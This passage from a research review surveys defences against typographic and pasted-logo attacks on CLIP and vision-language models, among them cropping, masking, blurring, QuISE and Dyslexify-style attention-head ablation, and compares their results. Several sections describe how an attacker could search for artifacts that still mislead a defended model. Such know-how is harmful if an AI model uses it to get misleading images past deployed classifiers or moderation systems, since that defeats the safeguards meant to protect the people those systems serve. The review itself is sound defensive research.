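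The search needs only the model's answers, so an attacker can run it on a defended classifier and choose artifacts that work despite the defence. Artifacts that the detector misses or the captioning model describes badly would rank highest, and the attacker would not need to know why they work.

None of these studies describes such a search. Qraitem and colleagues compared success rates with and without artifact information in the prompt, and *QuISE* used existing sets of attacked images. Their results therefore apply to attackers who don't adapt to the defence. The average reduction is a poor guide to the worst case, because a few of the 87,000 artifacts might be almost unaffected.

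A full search on a defended classifier would take a lot of computation, since every query also involves detection and captioning. A smaller test is to try the 1,000 best artifacts from the undefended search, and another 1,000 chosen at random, on ten images each with the defence in place, which takes 20,000 queries. The tester can then retest the 50 best on 100 new images each, for another 5,000 queries. If any of them still succeeds as often as the best artifacts did without the defence, the prompt gives little protection against an attacker who is willing to search.

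## Defences that edit the image or the model

An operator can also remove a mark before the model classifies the image, or switch off the parts of the model that respond to it. The best of these defences correct far more errors than artifact-aware prompting, but researchers have tested most of them only on written class names. We therefore have to partly infer how well they would work against a misspelling or a logo.

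### Cropping and masking

Qraitem and colleagues included two defences in SLANT that need no training. The first is ten-crop averaging. The program cuts five smaller pictures out of the image, one at each corner and one in the centre, and adds a mirrored copy of each. The model scores all ten, and the program averages the scores for each class:

$$\bar{s}_c(x) = \frac{1}{10} \sum_{i=1}^{10} s_c(x_i)$$

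A small logo appears in only some of the crops, so it affects only part of the average. In the earlier invented example, "senior" leads "child" by 3 points on the clean face and trails by 2 when the mark is added. If the mark appears in four of the ten crops, the average lead is (6 × 3 − 4 × 2) / 10 = 1, and the answer is correct again. If it appears in eight, the average is −1 and the attack succeeds.

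Smaller crops leave the mark out more often, but they also cut away more of the object. The mark's position matters too, because an attacker who pastes a logo in every corner gets one into all eight corner crops.

The second defence masks logos. It finds them with OWLv2, which detects objects from a written description, and paints a black box over each one. Unlike cropping, masking fails completely if the detector misses the logo.

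Cropping was generally more effective than masking on ImageNet, probably because the object fills a limited part of the picture and remains in most crops. Masking worked better on hateful memes, because a meme's meaning depends on its words and symbols together, and cropping cut some of them off. The moderation systems caught fewer hateful memes with cropping, even on memes without a pasted logo.

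Cropping and masking were about equally effective on average when CLIP chose adjectives for faces, but cropping worked much better for "selfish" and masking for "arrogant". On LLaVA, cropping was more effective. In some cases, neither defence came close to restoring the original performance.

These tests are unusually relevant to non-matching marks because the logos came from a search and many had no apparent connection to the target class. The tests do not separate logos with text from logos without it, so they cannot show whether either defence is weaker against one kind of logo.

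#### Blurring the text

An equally simple defence against text is to blur it. Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, used text-recognition software to find words printed on ImageNet pictures and heavily blurred those areas. Depending on the CLIP encoder, this raised accuracy on attacked images by 19 to 33 percentage points and changed accuracy on clean images by at most 0.3 points.

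The blur has to make the words illegible. The *QuISE* experiment that changed the look of pasted text included a milder blur, and all the changes together recovered only about a quarter of the lost accuracy. The heavy blur was tested under easy conditions, on words printed in three common fonts, which are simple for software to find. The heavy blur has to run on every image, and it erases useful text along with misleading text.

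### Replacing the text with something irrelevant

*QuISE* proposes a defence for LVLMs that preserves the model's ability to read. It replaces suspicious words with words unrelated to the question.

An experiment on 1,810 image-question pairs supports this choice. The researchers replaced the attack text with words that were relevant or irrelevant to the question, and that did or did not fit the picture. Among words relevant to the question, those that contradicted the picture lowered accuracy by 10 to 12 points more than those that fitted it. For irrelevant words, whether they fitted the picture made little difference. Words irrelevant to both the question and the picture were the safest replacement.

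The defence works as follows:

1. The LVLM lists the text it can read in the image, and text-recognition software supplies the locations.
2. The LVLM selects the pieces of text that might influence its answer to the current question.
3. An image-editing program removes them. The LVLM checks candidate words from a fixed list against the question and the cleaned image, and the program keeps two irrelevant ones for each location.
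4. The program writes these words into the picture, producing two edited images with different words.
5. The LVLM answers the question for the original image and for both edited images.

With $y_0$ for the answer to the original image and $y_1$ and $y_2$ for the answers to the edited ones, the final answer is

$$\hat{y} = \begin{cases} y_1 & \text{if } y_1 \text{ and } y_2 \text{ are valid and equal,} \\ y_0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

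Suppose a photograph shows a mug with a note reading "stapler", and two edited copies change the note to "theory" and "rhythm". When asked what the object is, the model should answer "mug" for both copies, and the program accepts that answer. When asked what the note says, the model gives a different answer for each copy, so the program keeps the answer for the original photograph, "stapler".

#### Results

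The test used the same 8,558 attacked images as the test of artifact-aware prompting:

| Model | No defence | Artifact-aware prompting | QuISE | Attack errors QuISE corrected | Correct answers QuISE lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 46.8% | 52.0% | 78.0% | 73.9% | 0.8% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 43.8% | 46.2% | 73.3% | 75.0% | 0.5% |
| InternVL3.5 | 33.2% | 45.2% | 63.4% | 70.3% | 1.1% |
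| GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7% | 71.9% | 85.8% | 67.9% | 0.8% |

QuISE's advantage over prompting is largest for self-generated attacks, where prompting helped little. Even so, InternVL3.5 answered only 39.2% of those questions correctly with QuISE. For GPT-4.1-mini, prompting was slightly better against text that blends into the scene, at 93.4% compared with 92.4% for QuISE.

QuISE did not turn any correct answers into wrong ones in 9,006 predictions on clean pictures of aircraft, food and everyday objects. On questions that required reading text, Qwen2.5-VL kept about 80% of its original score. Some loss remains because the two edited images can lead to the same wrong answer, for example if the model reads another sign instead.

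The second edited image protects the model's ability to read text. With only one, accuracy under attack was slightly higher than with two (79.4%), but the model kept only 40% of its reading score. Requiring three edited images to agree raised the share kept to 83% and lowered accuracy under attack to 77.4%. The defence takes extra time, since an image with suspicious text needs at least six calls to the LVLM as well as the editing.

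All the attacks used text that named or described a wrong answer. QuISE does not need to be given the attack word in advance, but it relies on the model to identify which words could mislead it. An LVLM would probably select "Retirement" for a question about someone's age, but it might not select "Abacus" for a question about an aircraft, even if the word affects its answer. Graphics without text pass through unchanged. If the model reports a brand name in a wordless logo, the software usually finds no matching text, and the program keeps the original answer.

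### Switching off the parts of CLIP that carry text

Someone who has the model's weights can edit the encoder instead of the image. Besides the image patches, CLIP's most common image encoders process one extra element, the class token, which gathers information from the patches as it passes through the layers. Its final state becomes the image vector. Each layer gathers this information through a dozen or more attention heads, small units that each determine how much to take from each patch.

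#### How Dyslexify finds the heads

Hufe and colleagues first trained simple classifiers to read either the object or the pasted word from the class token at each layer. Information about the object built up gradually. Information about the word was scarce in the early layers and rose abruptly in the second half of the network, which suggested that a few components supplied it.

To find them, the team added text to the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured where each head directed its attention. A head's score adds up, over all the images $x$, the share of its attention to patches that falls on text:

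$$T_h = \sum_{x} \frac{\text{attention from the class token to patches with text}}{\text{attention from the class token to all patches}}$$

The program then goes through the heads from the highest score down. It switches a head off if doing so improves accuracy on attacked images and keeps the total accuracy loss on clean images below one percentage point. It stops when switching off the next head would exceed that limit, or after ten heads in a row bring no improvement. Switching a head off means setting its output to the class token to zero and leaving everything else unchanged.

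Between 4.5% and 10.1% of the heads were enough. In a separate test, the team varied how strongly the chosen heads drew on the patches. The attacks worked better when the heads drew on the patches more strongly, which is good evidence that these heads carry the misleading text rather than merely respond to it.

#### Gains and costs

The table gives accuracy on ImageNet pictures with the name of a wrong class printed on them. The blurring defence is included for comparison:

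| Encoder | Clean images, no defence | Attacked, no defence | Attacked, Dyslexify | Attacked, text blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 74.4% | 46.9% | 66.8% | 68.5% |
| ViT-L | 79.8% | 51.9% | 72.2% | 75.1% |
| ViT-H | 83.7% | 54.1% | 75.3% | 80.0% |
| ViT-G | 83.2% | 46.7% | 68.8% | 79.6% |
| ViT-bigG | 85.1% | 61.9% | 78.6% | 80.8% |

Blurring did better than Dyslexify on every encoder, and using both defences together gave no real improvement over blurring alone. Dyslexify's practical advantage is that it adds no computation once the attention heads are switched off. On three sets of photographs with misleading labels, Dyslexify raised accuracy by 9 to 31 points.

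Dyslexify also worked on a medical version of CLIP that classifies skin lesions. On one melanoma dataset, misleading text lowered accuracy from 84.1% to 62.1%, and the method raised it to 81.4%.

Accuracy on clean ImageNet pictures fell by less than one percentage point. The largest loss on other clean images was 1.7 points, for ViT-L on aircraft. Reading accuracy fell much more. On a test of choosing the right word for a picture of that word, ViT-L fell from 65.8% to 35.5% and ViT-H from 63.5% to 51.3%. Hufe and colleagues therefore recommend the edited models only where resisting misleading text matters more than reading.

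They did not test the defence against attackers who adapt to it. They argue that such a test is not feasible because typographic attacks are not differentiable, so an attacker cannot use gradients to improve the text. But the search for web artifacts uses no gradients, and the team has released its edited models, so a tester could run that search on them.

### Faster ways to find the heads

Dyslexify needs labelled images, and choosing the heads took from about an hour for ViT-B to more than six hours for the larger encoders the team timed. Two later methods from a University of Virginia team reduce this effort.

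#### Random directions

*Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, July 2026) looks at what an attention head passes on as well as where it attends. A head can attend to a word and still pass on little information about it.

For each head in the last fifth of the layers, the program draws many random directions in the space of the head's outputs. A direction can stand for some feature, though nobody needs to know which. The program then asks how much this feature would grow if the head attended slightly more to a given patch. For patch $j$, the answer is

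$$A_j\,(V_j - F),$$

where $A_j$ is the attention the patch already gets, $V_j$ is how strongly it carries the feature, and $F$ is the attention-weighted average over all patches. A patch gets a positive value if it carries the feature more strongly than that average.

The program averages the positive values over the patches with text, giving $a_{\text{text}}$, and over the other patches, giving $a_{\text{other}}$. The head's score for that direction is

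$$\frac{a_{\text{text}}}{a_{\text{text}} + a_{\text{other}}}.$$

For example, if text patches average 0.03 and the others 0.01, the score is 0.75. The program averages these scores over all directions and images, and selects heads that score at least one standard deviation above the mean for their layer.

Liu and colleagues justify the random directions with a calculation. If each direction has a chance $p$ of isolating the text feature, then at least one of $K$ directions does so with probability $1 - (1-p)^K$. With $p$ at 1%, 299 directions give a 95% chance. The sample therefore probably contains a useful direction, but the method averages over all the directions, including the useless ones. A better argument for the method is that it turns out to select the right heads.

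The search uses 1,280 unlabelled images with text added in the margins and takes under a minute. The program then makes the class token attend only to itself in the selected heads, so it receives no information from the patches through those heads.

The table shows average accuracy over five encoders. The first three columns are for sets of photographs with misleading labels, and the fourth is for a set of ImageNet pictures to which an image generator added text in forms such as neon signs and billboards. Defense-Prefix, a method by Azuma and Matsui, trains a special word to put in front of every class name.

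| Defence | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT | Generated signs | Clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.1% | 51.3% | 54.8% | 57.7% | 81.5% |
| Defense-Prefix | 63.6% | 67.8% | 67.8% | 70.1% | 81.4% |
| Dyslexify, with little data | 67.0% | 67.6% | 70.1% | 72.8% | 81.3% |
| Dyslexify, original results | 68.5% | 70.7% | 72.2% | – | 81.0% |
| Random directions | 71.7% | 78.7% | 74.7% | 77.0% | 81.0% |

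The new method is the best on average, though not for every encoder. For ViT-L, the original Dyslexify did better on RTA-100 and PAINT.

#### Learned features and a score without labels

In November, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) replaced the random directions with learned ones in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*. They trained an additional network, called a sparse transcoder, on ordinary unlabelled images to describe each head's output as a combination of a few features.

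They then scored each feature by how similar its images are. The program collects the $N$ images that activate the feature most and averages the cosine between the CLIP vectors $v_i$ of every pair:

$$\text{clarity} = \frac{1}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} \cos(v_i, v_j)$$

A feature for Siamese cats gets a high clarity score because its images all show cats, while a feature for lettering gets a low one because product labels, book covers and watermarks have little in common besides text. The program selects heads whose features have unusually low clarity, so it needs neither labelled data nor images with added text. The team also tried using the learned features to select heads by the text score from July.

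The clarity score is less useful when the same few words appear on many of the scoring images. CLIP then treats those images as similar because of the words, so lettering features no longer stand out.

The second new idea is to switch a head off only when it is unusually active. The program records the strength $\varphi$ of the head's output on clean images, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and intervenes when

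$$\frac{\varphi - \mu}{\sigma} > \theta.$$

The team chose the threshold $\theta$ by measuring accuracy on labelled attacked images, so this version is not entirely label-free.

| Selection of heads | RTA-100 | Generated signs | Clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity score, always off | 69.9% | 75.3% | 80.5% |
| Text score, always off | 70.8% | 76.7% | 81.1% |
| Clarity score, off when unusually active | 67.7% | 74.8% | 81.4% |
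| Text score, off when unusually active | 69.4% | 76.2% | 81.2% |

The conditional version helps most where the permanent one does the most damage. With the clarity score, the largest encoder lost 3.3 points on clean images when the heads were always off, but 0.4 when they were switched off only as needed. An attacker might be able to exploit the condition, because faint text might mislead the encoder without activating the heads enough to switch them off.

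The table leaves out Disentangling and PAINT because the reported percentages imply that the November method and the earlier defences were scored on different numbers of images. On Disentangling, for example, the percentages are consistent only with 160 images for the November method and 180 for Defense-Prefix. On the two remaining sets, the November method beats the earlier defences but does no better than the random directions from July, which need no training. The November paper also reports that a direct calculation ranked heads by their attention to text at least as well as the learned features did. The transcoder is mainly useful for the clarity score, which is the only option here for someone who has no examples of images with added text.

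When the same number of heads was switched off at random, the average effect on attacked images over 20 draws per encoder ranged from a loss of 5.1 points to a gain of 7.9. Random selection also caused much larger losses on clean images than switching off the chosen heads did. The choice of heads therefore matters, at least for CLIP.

#### Little effect on LVLMs

These edits are much less effective for LVLMs. Hufe and colleagues warn that Dyslexify only keeps text out of the class token, while models such as LLaVA also use the patches, which still carry information about the text. The two later studies therefore set the selected heads' entire output to zero. In the July study, this raised accuracy on attacked images by 0.01 to 1.7 points across seven LVLMs. These increases are hardly the "substantial gains" that Liu and colleagues claim in their abstract.

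The November study's conclusions are more cautious. In one comparison, randomly chosen heads helped about as much as the selected ones on the easy and medium questions. The selected heads were clearly better only on the hard questions, by 28 correct answers out of 3,166. LVLM operators have better evidence for QuISE.

### Removing invented brand names

None of the edits to CLIP targets logos without words. In the closest experiment, Li and colleagues tried to stop LLaVA-1.6 from reporting text in such logos by editing the projection between its image encoder and its language model.

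For each wordless logo, they averaged the projection's output over all parts of the image and recorded whether LLaVA invented text. They then trained a simple classifier to predict this from the averaged numbers, with a penalty that forced it to rely on only a few of them. The 32 most predictive numbers are the directions in which the invented text seemed to be concentrated. The team set them to zero for every part of the image and ran the model again:

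| Numbers set to zero | Change in invented text on wordless logos | Change in accuracy on logos made of text |
|---|---|---|
| The 32 most predictive | −29.6 points | −3.2 points |
| 32 at random | Under 1 point | Under 1 point |

The random control shows that the effect comes from those particular numbers and not from damaging the projection in general. But LLaVA invented text for about 66% of wordless logos in the main test, so a reduction of this size would still leave it at roughly 37%.

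The team also tried limiting the model's output to words found by text-recognition software, and reports that the model still produced brand names. This is hard to explain if the limit was strict, because the software should find no words in a wordless logo.

This experiment used graphics without text, but each logo filled the picture, and the model's task was to report text. The team did not measure whether a pasted logo still changes the answer to a question about something else. LLaVA might stop reporting the word "Airbus" and still associate the logo with the company. The team also did not report how the edit affects ordinary questions about images. A useful next test would be to paste the most effective wordless logos onto photographs and compare success rates with and without the 32 numbers.

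### What tests on class names can reveal about other marks

A defence tested on class names should also work on misspellings if it does not depend on what the text means. Blurring should therefore work, because the software that locates the text to blur can find "senors" as easily as "senior". The software is less likely to find "J^P^N" or lettering drawn as part of a logo.

In November, Liu and colleagues repeated their search for CLIP's text heads, using scrambled characters in place of words. The heads ranked almost the same as before in ViT-B-16 (correlation 0.98) and similarly in ViT-H-14 (0.79). These heads respond to the look of writing, whether or not it forms a word. Switching them off should therefore also weaken attacks that use misspellings or related words, though the team didn't measure success rates for either.

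They also tried borders without writing, such as a plain rectangle or a texture. For ViT-H-14, these were nearly useless for finding the heads that matter, so those heads seem to be specific to writing. For ViT-B-16, plain borders worked almost as well as text. Its text heads apparently also respond to other things at the edge of the picture, so switching them off might also weaken the effect of some wordless graphics.

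The edits probably give little protection against most graphics without text, because they are designed to preserve the encoder's ability to recognise things by shape and colour. A red-and-white design may push the answer towards "Japan" through that same ability. If so, the small loss of accuracy on clean images is a sign that such designs can still influence the answer. Logos that the model treats as words could be an exception if the same attention heads process them, but nobody seems to have checked. For a graphic with text, the defence may remove the effect of the words and leave the effect of the design.

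Cropping makes no assumption about an artifact's content, so it naturally complements a text defence. It could weaken the graphics that blurring leaves untouched, whereas combining blurring with Dyslexify brought no added benefit because both remove text. No published test seems to have combined cropping with a text defence. To check whether a defence covers all three kinds of artifact, a tester can run the search on the defended model and report the results for each kind separately.

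### The defences compared

Reading losses and clean-image costs in this table come from different tests and models, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Defence | What it must know about the mark | Access needed | Cost on clean images | Loss of reading | Artifacts tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artifact-aware prompting | Its words or a description | Prompts | Varies by model | Varies; can weaken useful text | All three kinds |
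| Ten-crop averaging | Nothing, but it should be small | Scores for each crop | Fewer hateful memes caught | Text at the edges | Logos from a search |
| Logo masking | Its location | Input image | Depends on false detections | Words inside logos | Logos from a search |
| Blurring text | Its location | Input image | Up to 0.3 points | All text that the software finds | Class names |
| QuISE | Its location and possible influence | Input image and text answers | No correct answers lost in 9,006 | About 20% of the score on one LVLM | Text naming or describing a wrong answer |
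| Dyslexify | That it contains writing | Weights and labelled images | Usually under 1 point, at most 1.7 | 9 to 31 points | Class names |
| Random directions (July 2026) | That it contains writing | Weights and unlabelled images | 0.5 points on average | Not measured | Class names |
| Learned features (November 2026) | That it contains writing | Weights and unlabelled images; labels for the conditional version | 0.2 to 1.0 points on average | Not measured | Class names; scrambled text only for finding heads |
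| Editing LLaVA's projection | That it makes the model invent text | Weights and examples of invented text | Not measured | 3.2 points on logos made of text | Wordless logos, but not as attacks |
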